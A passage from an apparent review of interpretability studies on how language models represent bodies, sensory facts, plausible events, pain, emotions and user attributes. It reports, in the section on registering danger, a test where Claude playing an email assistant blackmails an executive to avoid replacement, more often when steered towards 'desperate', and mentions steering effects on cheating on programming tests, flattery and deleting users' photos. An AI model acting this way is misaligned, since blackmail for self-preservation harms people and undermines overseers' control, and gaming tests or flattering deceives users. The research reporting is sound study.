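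In the behavioural half of the study, Hicke and colleagues compared human stories with those that 19 chatbots wrote for the same 1,000 prompts. Every chatbot differed from the human writers on at least ten of the twelve scales, though usually not by much. Google's Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less.

Hicke and colleagues suspect that some models avoid sensory language because of *instruction tuning*, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that human judges prefer. In a public collection of 44,848 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the rejected ones contained more language of sight, touch, smell and the hand, while the preferred ones contained more interoceptive language. The models that avoid sensory language tend to avoid the kinds that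 were more common in rejected replies, with a correlation of 0.92 across the twelve scales for Llama 3.3 70B.

This is suggestive, but each correlation is based on only twelve points, and for the four Gemini models it runs the other way. The study didn't test any chatbot as it was before instruction tuning, so it can't show that the tuning caused the change. If tuning did cause it, behavioural tests would understate what a model has learned about bodies, because the model would also have learned to leave some of it out.

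### Questions that a body makes easy

Some facts about bodies are so obvious to anyone who has one that people rarely write them down. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,400 four-option multiple-choice questions about such facts. For example, a test-taker might have to say whether frying or steaming fish makes more noise, or whether the elbows are above the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. They gave the questions to 24 models and seven graduate students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the three best models.

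| | All questions | Visual and spatial | Hearing, touch, taste, smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 68.7 | 61.1 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models perform poorly on embodied knowledge. That is true of the total, but the total depends on the mix of questions, 1,000 of which are visual and spatial. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet,

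(1,000 × 60.0 + 400 × 91.6) / 1,400 ≈ 69.0

The best models did slightly better than the students on the senses that a chatbot lacks most completely, such as taste and smell. Nearly all of their shortfall came from tasks that involved imagining shapes, symbols and postures and working out what happens when something moves.

The 200 questions about the body were the second-hardest group, after symbols. One was about how the distance between knee and hip changes as someone whips a leg. No model chose the right option on the first attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the distance shrinks as the leg flexes, but it stays the same because the thigh bone runs from one joint to the other. Claude could almost certainly have named that bone if asked, so it seems to have had the anatomical fact but not used it to work out how a leg can move. Yang and colleagues found no particular body part or type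 of movement behind the errors and attributed them to a general weakness in spatial reasoning.

The 69% figure comes from 2024 models. Later systems may be much better at spatial reasoning, so the figure is not a reliable guide to the current state of the art.

The human score is also an imperfect upper limit for the models. The students got only 66% on questions about the hue and brightness of colours. After extra training on 1,120 of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered all the remaining colour questions correctly, and its overall accuracy rose from 58% to 79%. Because it did so much better than the students on colour, it probably learned what the question writers had in mind. On the body questions, the same training raised its accuracy only from 48% to 65%. In four matched pairs of models, training on images as well as text added an average of only 2.3 percentage points.

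The benchmark also tests models' internal representations. Yang and colleagues took 349 sensory adjectives, each with a synonym and an antonym, such as "dry" with "waterless" and "wet", and placed them in ordinary sentences. They checked whether a model's final-layer activations for each adjective were more similar to those for its synonym or its antonym. Random guessing would score 50%. BERT, from 2018, was the most accurate at 72%, while Qwen2-7B scored 63% and GPT-2 scored 50%.

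Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors, scored 68%, higher than all but two of the other 15 models. So by the second test for representing a property, most of these activations contain nothing about sensory contrasts beyond what word associations supply. The errors suggest the same, since the models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". However, the final layer may be a poor place to look for these contrasts, because it is used to predict the next word, and wet and dry are about equally good predictions after "The towel was completely…".

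### The laptop that bought the teacher

Knowledge of bodies also includes knowledge of what can happen to them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tests more broadly which events models treat as plausible. It uses pairs of sentences built from the same words, so a baseline that ignores word order can't tell them apart. In some pairs, the second sentence is impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, it is merely unlikely, as when a boy tutors his nanny.

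Kauf and colleagues tested five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, and compared them with simpler systems built from statistics about which nouns go with which verbs. In their main test, which was behavioural, a model passed if it gave the plausible sentence a higher probability than the implausible one.

| Share of pairs correct | Best simple system | Five language models | People |
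|---|---|---|---|
| Possible against impossible | 0.90 | 0.93–0.98 | 1.00 |
| Likely against unlikely | 0.62 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.95 |

A model's recovered share can be calculated the same way as a probe's, with the simple system's score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. MPT scored 0.97 on impossible events and 0.84 on unlikely ones, so its recovered shares were (0.97 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.70 and (0.84 − 0.62) / 0.38 ≈ 0.58. The models' raw scores on impossible events are almost perfect, but the simple system scores 0.90 on them using only a table of nouns and verbs.

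Kauf and colleagues think they know why. The verb "bought" needs a living buyer, so a system that has learned this one rule can reject the laptop without any picture of what buying involves. That is the animacy distinction again. The unlikely pairs offer no such shortcut, and there the models made some strange choices. Four of the five gave a higher probability to a tour guide chasing a lion than to a lion chasing a tour guide. (The unusual spelling "tour-guide" may have contributed.)

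Kauf and colleagues found the same pattern inside the models. Linear probes separated possible from impossible sentences almost perfectly in the later layers, but did less well on likely and unlikely ones, and a probe trained on the first kind lost accuracy when applied to the second. The models' judgments also depended heavily on wording. When the words of a sentence were replaced with near-synonyms, so that an instructor purchased a computer, people's plausibility ratings for the two versions correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56.

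They attribute this partly to text itself. People write about what is remarkable and leave out what everyone takes for granted, so unusual events are overrepresented in text, while impossible ones almost never appear. They proposed a harder test, using sentences that describe impossible events without breaking any rule about which nouns a verb accepts, such as "The man was killed twice". A model needs some information about death to reject that sentence.

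### Ice, snow, fire, yesterday

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) went some way towards that test and examined models' internal representations. It distinguished four kinds of event: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday *inconceivable*, meaning that it makes no sense in any world. Its main set of sentences comes from *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, which found that people sort such sentences into the four categories very consistently.

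For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues computed a direction in the activations:

*v* = average of (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Here *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the activations at the final full stop of two matching sentences, for instance a probable one and an impossible one. The researchers then took new pairs and counted a pair as correct if the probable sentence lay further along *v*. They call these directions *modal difference vectors*, because philosophers use "modal" for questions of possibility.

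They tested eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences at least as well as the model's own sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. Results in smaller models were mixed. Only five of the eleven models are that large, so the threshold is rough. The order in which the distinctions appear is more informative. Both during training and from the early layers to the later ones, models first separate nonsense from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and last the improbable from the impossible. Brown University's account of the work, published by Neuroscience News as *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, reports roughly 85% accuracy on that last distinction.

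Two of the checks tested whether the directions depend on wording. Lepori and colleagues computed the directions from sentences that break the laws of physics, such as one about baking a cake in a freezer, and then applied them to other kinds of sentences, including biological ones about being born with two wings. They also tested the directions on Kauf's swapped pairs, in which both sentences contain the same words. The directions worked in both cases. They also worked on pairs where sentence probabilities were misleading because the nonsensical sentence has the more fitting word. For example, research "funded by the microscope" sounds more familiar than research "funded by the traveler", but only a traveler can fund anything.

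Even so, the study lacks a strict text baseline. It compares its results with sentence probabilities and with other directions inside the same models. Many of its pairs differ in one word, and static word vectors may well encode that "yesterday" can't be poured over a drink. For those pairs, the published scores don't show how much the activations add beyond word vectors.

The match with human judgments is the best evidence in the study because it concerns degrees of possibility, not just categories. In some of the data, people had labelled events "possible" or "impossible", and they often disagreed. Lepori and colleagues measured how far each sentence lay along three of their directions and trained a small predictor to estimate, from these measurements, the share of people who would call the event possible. Tested on one unseen sentence at a time, it fitted the human data better than a predictor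 based on sentence probability. Three of their examples, all from Gemma-2-9B, concern a limit of the human body.

| "Someone is about to stay awake for…" | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Only the unit of time changes, and nothing in the sentence states how long a person can go without sleep, so the model must have learned that in training. Its estimates are too cautious at both ends, but they fall in the right order and at roughly the right place, while the sentence probabilities barely move. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so they show what the method can do, not how often it succeeds.

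There is less evidence that models use the directions. Lepori and colleagues added them to the activations of two small models and let the models finish sentences. Gemma-2-2B normally ended "Someone fed the child with a" with a spoon or a bottle of milk. When it was steered towards the impossible, its completions included a song, a video game and a snake. But when Llama-3.2-3B completed a sentence about what someone treated a wound with, the same kind of steering produced fragments such as "Japanese" and "real-life". On average, steering towards the impossible made the continuations more surprising than steering towards the improbable did, and steering towards nonsense made them more surprising still. But disrupting a model also makes its text more surprising, and the researchers compared steering with no steering, not with an equally strong push in a random direction. They call this evidence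 preliminary.

Lepori says in the university's account that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The sleep example fits this. But a direction that sorts finished sentences doesn't show whether the model represents *why* something can't happen. The model could represent separate constraints about sleep and fire, or more generally which stories people treat as fantasy.

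So far the evidence concerns people in general. The sentences about sleep have "someone" as their subject, and the limit applies to everybody. A small change to the design would test this for an individual. One text could begin "Marcus broke both legs this morning" and another "Marcus bought a coat this morning", and both would continue "He is about to run for the bus", which describes something people do every day. If the activation at the final full stop is closer to "impossible" after the first opening, the model has applied general knowledge about legs to Marcus's legs as they are now. A third text, in which his brother has the broken legs, would show whether the model had only reacted to the word "broke".

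### Does the missing body matter?

Theories of embodied cognition, which Xu and colleagues describe as one side of a long debate, hold that we form concepts through our senses and movements. On this view, someone who has never seen red lacks part of the concept, however much they have read about red things. A language model is an extreme case because it has no senses at all. Some critics think that processes inside the body matter more than the senses. People must keep temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits to stay alive, and hunger, thirst and exhaustion are how we notice when something is drifting out of range. A model can learn everything written about thirst, but lacking water does it no harm, so these critics argue that it has words for bodily needs without the needs that give those words their point.

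The first version of the objection predicts the fall in agreement on the sensory and movement scales. The mistake about the leg fits too, because people can check the answer by moving their own hip and knee.

Language models have no bodies, but people who do have written an enormous amount about what bodies do. Blind people are the usual human example of learning about the senses through language. Many of them use and understand colour words much as sighted people do, and they can only have learned this from others. Kauf and colleagues mention that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals resemble what someone would learn from how sighted people talk, including the gaps. Yang and colleagues cite the same research to make the opposite point, that blind participants had difficulty sorting animals by colour. They add that blind people still have touch and hearing, which models don't.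 The example shows that language can transmit a good deal of sensory knowledge, though some of it is lost.

What models fail to learn about bodies seems to depend on what people write down. Cooks and reviewers compare tastes constantly, which may be why models that can't taste could match the students on food. People rarely write down where their elbows are. If this is right, the gaps in a model's knowledge of bodies should follow the gaps in the written record more closely than they follow which senses the model has. That would explain why the models in Yang's study did worst on vision, even though some of them had been trained on it directly.

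This reply works less well against the argument from internal states, which is not mainly about missing facts. Someone could accept that a model has all the information about thirst and still deny that it grasps what thirst is like or why it matters, and better ratings and benchmark scores wouldn't settle that disagreement.

Ruth's case separates the two issues unusually clearly. She feels fine, so her own interoception doesn't warn her of the damage, and a friend who had once felt just as well after an overdose could judge no better. People know about the damage because doctors measured it in blood samples and recorded what happened to the patients. A model can learn that from text as well as a medical student can.

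## Do models connect pain, illness and danger with the person affected?

The message about Ruth describes an injury that doesn't hurt yet. Most writing about harm has more obvious signs, such as people crying out, complaining or looking frightened, and researchers who search for harm inside language models have mostly looked for pain and fear. It is fairly easy to find a pattern in a model that goes with pain, but harder to tell whether the pain belongs to the speaker, someone the speaker is describing or, in a conversation with a chatbot, the character the model is playing.

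### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 first-person sentences in ten categories. Five cover pain in a broad sense: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as humiliation), moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (failing at something repeatedly). The other five are controls: fear; anger and disgust; bad events in the world; bodily sensations that don't hurt; and neutral statements. Every sentence ends in "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". They recorded the activation at the final colon, where the model is about to supply the feeling.

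The pain direction is a difference between two averages:

*v* = average activation of the pain sentences − average activation of the control sentences

The team then removed from *v* the directions along which the control sentences vary most, so that differences unrelated to pain would not distort it. A new sentence's score is how far its activation lies along *v*.

On sentences not used to calculate the direction, the scores separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the model (median 0.98). The AUC was 0.85 to 0.94 on a second set of sentences, which follow a template where only a word or two changes between categories. The smallest models did about as well as the largest. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants also did about as well as those that had, so the direction seems to come from learning to predict ordinary text.

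To check whether the direction responds to wounds instead of pain, the researchers wrote sentences about injuries that explicitly don't hurt. Pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above average, while painless injuries scored between 0.4 below and 0.3 above. The direction therefore responds mostly to felt pain. But in every model the painless injuries still scored above the other controls, and the team counts injury as a minor confound. Ruth's injury is painless too, so we would probably learn little about her from this direction even if it worked perfectly.

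Tagliabue and colleagues had first looked for pain among dictionary features in three models. They kept 110 features that differed between pain and control sentences in several comparisons, but none tracked pain reliably. Many responded to people expressing emotion, or to unpleasantness in general. Seven features had labels such as "pain" or "pain and discomfort", and only one became active, in one or two of fifteen comparisons. Yet all three models completed all 20 physical-pain sentences with "Pain", so the information was available in the models, but the feature labels were a poor guide to where.

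### What the vocabulary of pain gives away

Barenholtz reran these tests on the same sentences with static word vectors in place of activations.

| Test | Static word vectors | 25 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pain against controls, natural sentences (AUC) | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain against controls, templated sentences (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Pain against intense pleasure (AUC) | 0.66–0.71 | separate in every model, no held-out figure |
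| Overlap with the direction for sadness | 0.10–0.19 | 0.38 |

On the natural sentences, the median model scores 0.98, which is (0.98 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) ≈ 0.83 of the way from the floor of 0.88 to the ceiling of 1. The weakest model gets only a quarter of the way. The comparison slightly favours the models because each could use the best of its many layers, but most of them do encode something about these sentences that an average of word vectors does not capture.

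The result for intense pleasure supports the same conclusion. The language models separated painful scenes from thrilling ones every time. A direction built from word vectors can separate painful scenes from dull ones but has trouble separating them from thrilling ones, perhaps because descriptions of pain and pleasure use similarly intense words.

Barenholtz found no such advantage in the evidence that the direction is specific to pain. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a direction for fear and 0.21 with one for negative emotion, which made pain look distinct from distress in general. However, the team had built the pain direction by subtracting a mix that was one-fifth the average of the fear sentences and one-fifth the average of the negative-emotion sentences, and this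 subtraction itself pushes the pain direction away from both.

When the team measured every direction against neutral sentences only, the cosines rose to 0.58 for fear and 0.77 for negative emotion. Static word vectors show the same rise, to between 0.54 and 0.61 for fear and between 0.71 and 0.76 for negative emotion. So pain shares much with fear, as one would expect, and the part that remains after subtracting fear also appears in static word vectors, which capture word associations.

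### Whose pain is it?

Tagliabue and colleagues also rewrote their sentences in the third person, so that the knife slices into someone else's finger. The average score of the pain sentences dropped in all 25 models, from +0.84 to −0.07 overall. The team also tried four sets of static word vectors. Scores rose with two of them, hardly changed with a third, and fell substantially only with the fourth, from +0.68 to +0.29. The models therefore represented who was hurt, which the averaged word vectors don't capture.

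It doesn't follow that they were ignoring the other person's pain. If the third-person sentences also end in "I feel:", as the description of the method suggests, then the "I" is a bystander, who isn't in pain when someone else cuts a finger. A probe placed at the words "I feel" is likely to pick up what the speaker feels.

In the next experiment, the team wrote 420 short conversations and read the activation just before the model replied. In some, the user mistreats the model by insulting it, rejecting its work or making it doubt what happened. In others, the user is suffering, and the rest are ordinary chats and requests. Mistreatment scored +0.43 on the pain direction, ordinary conversation −0.35 and the user's suffering −0.60. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories and below factual questions.

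This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents people in pain. The models did represent that something was wrong, because directions for fear and negative emotion, built in the same way, scored higher when the user was suffering than when the user was abusive. But the pain direction represents the pain of someone other than the user.

Wording accounts for part of the pattern. Static word vectors also put the user's physical pain last or nearly last in three of the four sets, so the score of −1.43 alone is weak evidence. But they did not reproduce the gap between mistreatment and the user's suffering, which was 1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and +0.30 in the word vectors. Speaking directly to the model also raises the score, whatever the message says. Sixty messages of praise, compassion and support scored −0.03, well above ordinary conversation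 but well below abuse.

In the best control, the team changed the target of 60 hostile messages and almost nothing else, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The score fell by between 0.39 and 0.51, depending on the type of message, which removed about half of the rise above ordinary conversation. It fell in at least 22 of the 25 models for each type. Because the two versions use nearly the same words, the drop rules out a direction that responds only to insulting words. However, a user who calls himself an idiot may also come across as unhappy, which would lower the score for a different reason.

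Swapping the roles suggests that the direction isn't specific to the model's own pain. When the assistant spoke the hostile lines and the researchers read the activation where the *user* was about to reply, the score was +0.46, almost unchanged. They also replaced the chat format with two numbered speakers. Abuse scored +0.57 when the second speaker introduced itself as a nurse called Maria, +0.58 as Marie Curie and +0.59 as a talking teapot.

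On this evidence, the direction tracks whoever is about to speak after being attacked, whether or not that speaker has a body. This is weaker evidence that models ignore bodies than it may seem, because the attacks are verbal, and a talking teapot in a story can presumably mind an insult as much as a nurse can. Physical harm, such as a fall onto a stone floor, would be a more informative test. The one-line introductions were also weak. Even instruction-tuned models dropped the role of nurse or teapot in about a third of the replies that showed any identity, and the team draws no conclusion about which self, if any, the direction tracks.

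### Steering towards pain

The team also steered all 25 models with the pain direction while they completed 50 dull sentences, such as ones about putting something in a drawer, that again ended in "I feel:". At low strength, the models wrote about being trapped or suffocating. At higher strength, they wrote about being failures, worthless and unloved, and at the highest strength, most of them produced repetitive or nonsensical text.

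References to the body were rare in these results. The direction built from the templated sentences raises the probability of words like "burning" and "excruciating" when applied directly to the model's vocabulary, but when the researchers steered with it, the model mostly produced text about shame and inadequacy. The researchers suggest that physical pain may matter less to what models learn, or that a system without a body has little use for it.

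The direction may reflect how it was built more than how the models represent pain. Four of the five kinds of pain averaged to make it are not physical, and bodily sensation was one of the controls subtracted from it. Both choices shift the direction away from bodily pain. Building a direction from the physical-pain sentences alone, with fear and ordinary injury talk as controls, would show whether the models have a separate representation of bodily pain.

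One of the paper's experiments gave steered models a choice of two buttons, copying studies in which animals in pain dose themselves with painkillers. The team used three Qwen 2.5 models, which they had first trained to stop denying that they have feelings. One button would relieve "your pain", often with a harmful side effect for someone, such as a painful zap to the user. The other flipped a switch connected to nothing. When relief meant zapping the user, the 32-billion-parameter model chose it in 1.5% of trials without steering, 52% with the pain direction and 34% with random directions of the same size.

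In some trials, pressing the relief button switched the steering off, and in others it did nothing. When the button also caused harm, the two larger models pressed it again in 24–72% of trials after real relief and in 88–97% after fake relief. Steering with a random direction instead of the pain direction produced nearly the same gap in the 32-billion-parameter model (52 points, against 58). Repeat pressing therefore seems to depend on whether the researchers are still disturbing the model's activations, rather than on pain specifically.

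J. E. Allchin and two co-authors replicated and extended the experiment, and put that verdict in their title, *Steering, not relief-seeking* (2026). Other analysts who worked from the released code and logs reached similar conclusions, though none of these replications has been peer-reviewed. The latest version of *The Pain Axis* agrees and adds its own evidence. When relief had no downside, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered one (56% against 86%). Removing the promise of relief from the harmful button didn't make the model avoid that button either. The table shows how often the same model chose the first option in several such pairs.

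| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

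Steering with the pain direction has an effect that fear and random directions don't, but the effect is hard to interpret. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button in reply to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering may simply make the model more likely to name the button with the more alarming description. At half the steering strength, most of the effect disappears, and at one and a half times the strength, the model's choices depend on which button comes first.

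The direction also doesn't have this effect when it becomes active without steering. In 140 saved conversations in which the user abused the model, the unsteered model never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials. The result on the third of the four tests is therefore mixed. The text changes as "pain" predicts, but a creature in pain would try to make it stop, and the steered models didn't.

### Emotions in stories and in conversation

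Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar method to find emotion directions, which they call vectors, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories on 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion. The vector for "afraid" is the average activation over the fear stories, from the fiftieth token onwards, minus the average over all the emotions. They too removed the directions that vary most in neutral text.

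The instructions told Claude never to use the emotion word or its synonyms in a story. The resulting vector therefore can't represent just the word itself, but it could still represent the words that often appear with it. Barenholtz mentions a story that conveys "desperate" without using the word, about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and whose wife has left him.

Since the original stories are not public, Barenholtz ran the same procedure on 709 stories about twelve emotions, which a small Qwen model had written under the same instructions. Static word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41–51% of stories on new topics, where guessing would get about 8%. The vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, still got 28–33%. On Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by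 only about a point, to 0.78–0.81. Without Claude's score on the same stories, nobody can calculate how much its activations add beyond word vectors, but the fact that emotions can be decoded from stories is weak evidence by itself.

Conversations are more informative, because the user and the assistant may feel, or express, different things. In one prompt, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing. In another, the user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Across eight such prompts, the vectors' values at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with their values just before the reply (0.11). The value of the "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight. The values just before the reply also predicted the emotional tone of Claude's reply better (0.87) than the values at the end of the user's message did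 (0.59).

The vectors thus follow the user's apparent state while the user is talking and the assistant's during its own turn. To test whether the model also represents the other speaker's emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they set the two speakers' emotions independently. They found two sets of directions, nearly at right angles to each other. The first represents the current speaker's emotion, and the second represents the other speaker's emotion, mixed with how the current speaker might react to it.

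Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, since the same directions worked when the researchers relabelled the two as "Person 1" and "Person 2". This fits the pain results, in which the direction tracked whoever was about to reply, even when the roles changed. However, Tagliabue and colleagues built their direction from first-person sentences and found that it didn't respond to the user's pain. If models represent pain the way Claude represents emotions, the user's pain could lie along a second direction that they didn't extract.

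The Anthropic team also looked for a record of a character's feelings that persists while the character talks about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues that included hidden and unexpressed emotions. It chose the right one of fifteen emotions 39–83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so the team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

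None of this work covers physical states. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also learn representations of hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort, but they left these out because an AI assistant rarely expresses them. That is reasonable in a study of the assistant, but the people it talks to are often hungry, tired or in discomfort.

### When only the dose changes

The most persuasive evidence comes from graded scenarios like the rising dose of Tylenol, which averaged word vectors can't test. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a message has *n* words with vectors *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, its score along a direction *d* is

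score = (*d*·*u*₁ + *d*·*u*₂ + … + *d*·*u*ₙ) / *n*

Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 replaces one term in the sum, so the score changes by

*d*·(*u*₈₀₀₀ − *u*₁₀₀₀) / *n*

Changing the number in a message about Tylenol changes the average of its word vectors in exactly the same way as it would in a message of equal length about sugar, even though 8,000 mg of sugar is only about two teaspoons. The average therefore cannot represent that a number is dangerous because of the thing it measures. To do that, a system has to combine the dose with the drug.

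Sofroniew and colleagues looked at where in Claude this combination happens. In this version, a cheerful user says they have taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, feel great and have no pain left, and asks for help getting more. The two prompts differ by a single digit. At that digit, the early layers show no clear difference in the emotion vectors. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the higher dose, and the gap is widest just before the reply.

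Part of that rise occurs while Claude is still processing the user's words, even though the user isn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation, not the emotion the user expresses. This is very close to Ruth's case, because the person feels fine, the wording is upbeat, and recognizing the danger requires knowing what that dose does to a human being.

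In another pair of prompts, a user says that ten years of marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" vector stays less active throughout the party description in the "hard" version, even though the words there are identical. A predictor that used only those words would score both versions equally, but one that averaged the whole message could still pick up "hard" or "good". The dose scenario is stronger evidence because the number has no emotional tone of its own.

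The main weakness is scale, since the evidence comes from a few hand-written templates tested on one model whose activations outsiders can't examine. A comparison with a harmless substance would be easy to add and would show whether the vector responds to the combination of substance and dose or just to large numbers near "mg".

The vector isn't specific to bodies, either. The prompt that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote to evoke "afraid" is about a burglar and a phone running out of battery. One could compare a model's activations for a dangerous dose with those for an equally alarming financial loss. If the difference also appeared for drownings and falls, it would be a better candidate for a representation of danger to a living body than any fear vector.

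### Registering danger and being moved by it

A model can register danger to someone without being disposed to do anything about it. In one test in Anthropic's study, for example, Claude plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and is about to have Alex replaced. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "desperate" vector becomes active when Claude processes an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep his secret, and again when Claude, as Alex, weighs its options and decides to blackmail him.

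An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials, though the released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test. When they steered the early version slightly towards "desperate", the rate rose to 72%, and an equal push away from it lowered the rate to zero. The vector that picked up the executive's desperation therefore also made the model more likely to exploit it. A vector can accurately represent another person's distress and still make the model more likely to act against that person, depending on whose distress it represents when the model acts.

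Steering a model towards warmth can make its replies less safe. In one test, a user is scared to paint disasters because they believe the paintings come true. Without steering, Claude explained how coincidences can look like predictions and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. When steered towards "loving", it told the user not to fear their gift and to paint hopeful things. This reply was kinder in tone but worse for a frightened person with a false belief. Across such tests, the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made Claude more inclined to agree with users, while the "afraid" vector made it harsher.

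The graded scenarios show that a dangerous dose increases the activation of the fear vectors, and the steering experiments show that emotion vectors can change behaviour. But the main steering experiments tested the model's preferences, blackmail, cheating on programming tests and flattery, so they don't show how the fear vectors affect advice to someone who has taken an overdose.

Researchers could test whether the fear vectors affect the advice by suppressing them while Claude processes the cheerful request for more Tylenol, then checking whether it still refuses and tells the user to go to hospital. If the advice got worse, the pattern that registers the danger would also help to produce the response. If the advice stayed the same, information about the dose would be reaching it by some other route, and the rise in fear-vector activity would be a side effect. The advice could still be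 good in that case, since responding well to an emergency doesn't require fear.

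## What does a model infer about the user it is talking to?

The user asking about Ruth's overdose is her sibling, and the right advice depends on the sibling's situation as well as Ruth's. Someone in the flat with her can find the packet, count the missing tablets and let the paramedics in, while someone two hundred miles away can only make phone calls. An emergency call handler would want to know early on whether the caller was with Ruth, but wouldn't need to know the caller's education. Interpretability researchers know much more about how models represent a user's education than about how they represent where the user is.

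### Four attributes on a dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) aimed to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. They studied four attributes (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status) in the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B. To train probes, they needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations, with one model playing both sides. For a male user, they instructed the model to make the conversation reflect his gender and to be creative about the topic.

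The researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the same with another attribute) to the end of each conversation and took the activation at the last token. The *reading probes*, which used this activation, identified the right category for 94–98% of new conversations, depending on the attribute. The *control probes* used the activation at the end of the user's last message, with no added sentence, and were right for 91–96%.

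The team then built a chat window with a live display of the probes' output and invited 19 people to use it for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display matched the participants' self-reported age, gender and education 78% of the time.

The 78% accuracy is no evidence that the probes worked, because a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right on at least 47 of 57 counts, or 82%. All 19 participants had a degree, at least 17 were in the 18 to 64 age category, and 11 were women. This doesn't mean that the probes failed, since they had no information about whom the team had recruited.

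One participant, a man who had said nothing about his gender, complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The display showed that the chatbot took him for a woman. The probe's reading was wrong about his gender, but it matched how the chatbot was treating him. The team saw several such cases. If a model has a user model at all, it consists of assumptions about the user, which may be false.

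### What counting words can do

Garg tested how much of the probes' accuracy the wording of the conversations could explain. He fitted a simple classifier to counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same invented conversations.

| Attribute | Guessing the commonest category | Word and letter counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
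| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the word counter, and every control probe scores below the word counter. The largest lead, for gender, is about ten conversations out of 480.

The word-count classifier did just as well with the user's messages alone, so the clues are in what the invented users write. Some of these clues reflect which model wrote the conversation. When Garg fitted the classifier to GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy on gender fell to 76%. Chen's team had also asked GPT-4 to check the labels but gave up on education, partly because GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's education unless the user stated it. The word-count classifier got 97% on education. It may have learned how a language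 model writes when pretending to be a school-leaver, which would be little help in recognising a real one.

Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. The instruction was to make the attribute show, so a system that had worked out who the user was and one that only recognised typical vocabulary would both score about 0.97. Garg also concludes that the test can't distinguish the two. Doing so would require conversations in which the attribute matters but the wording doesn't reveal it.

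### Changing the user without changing the text

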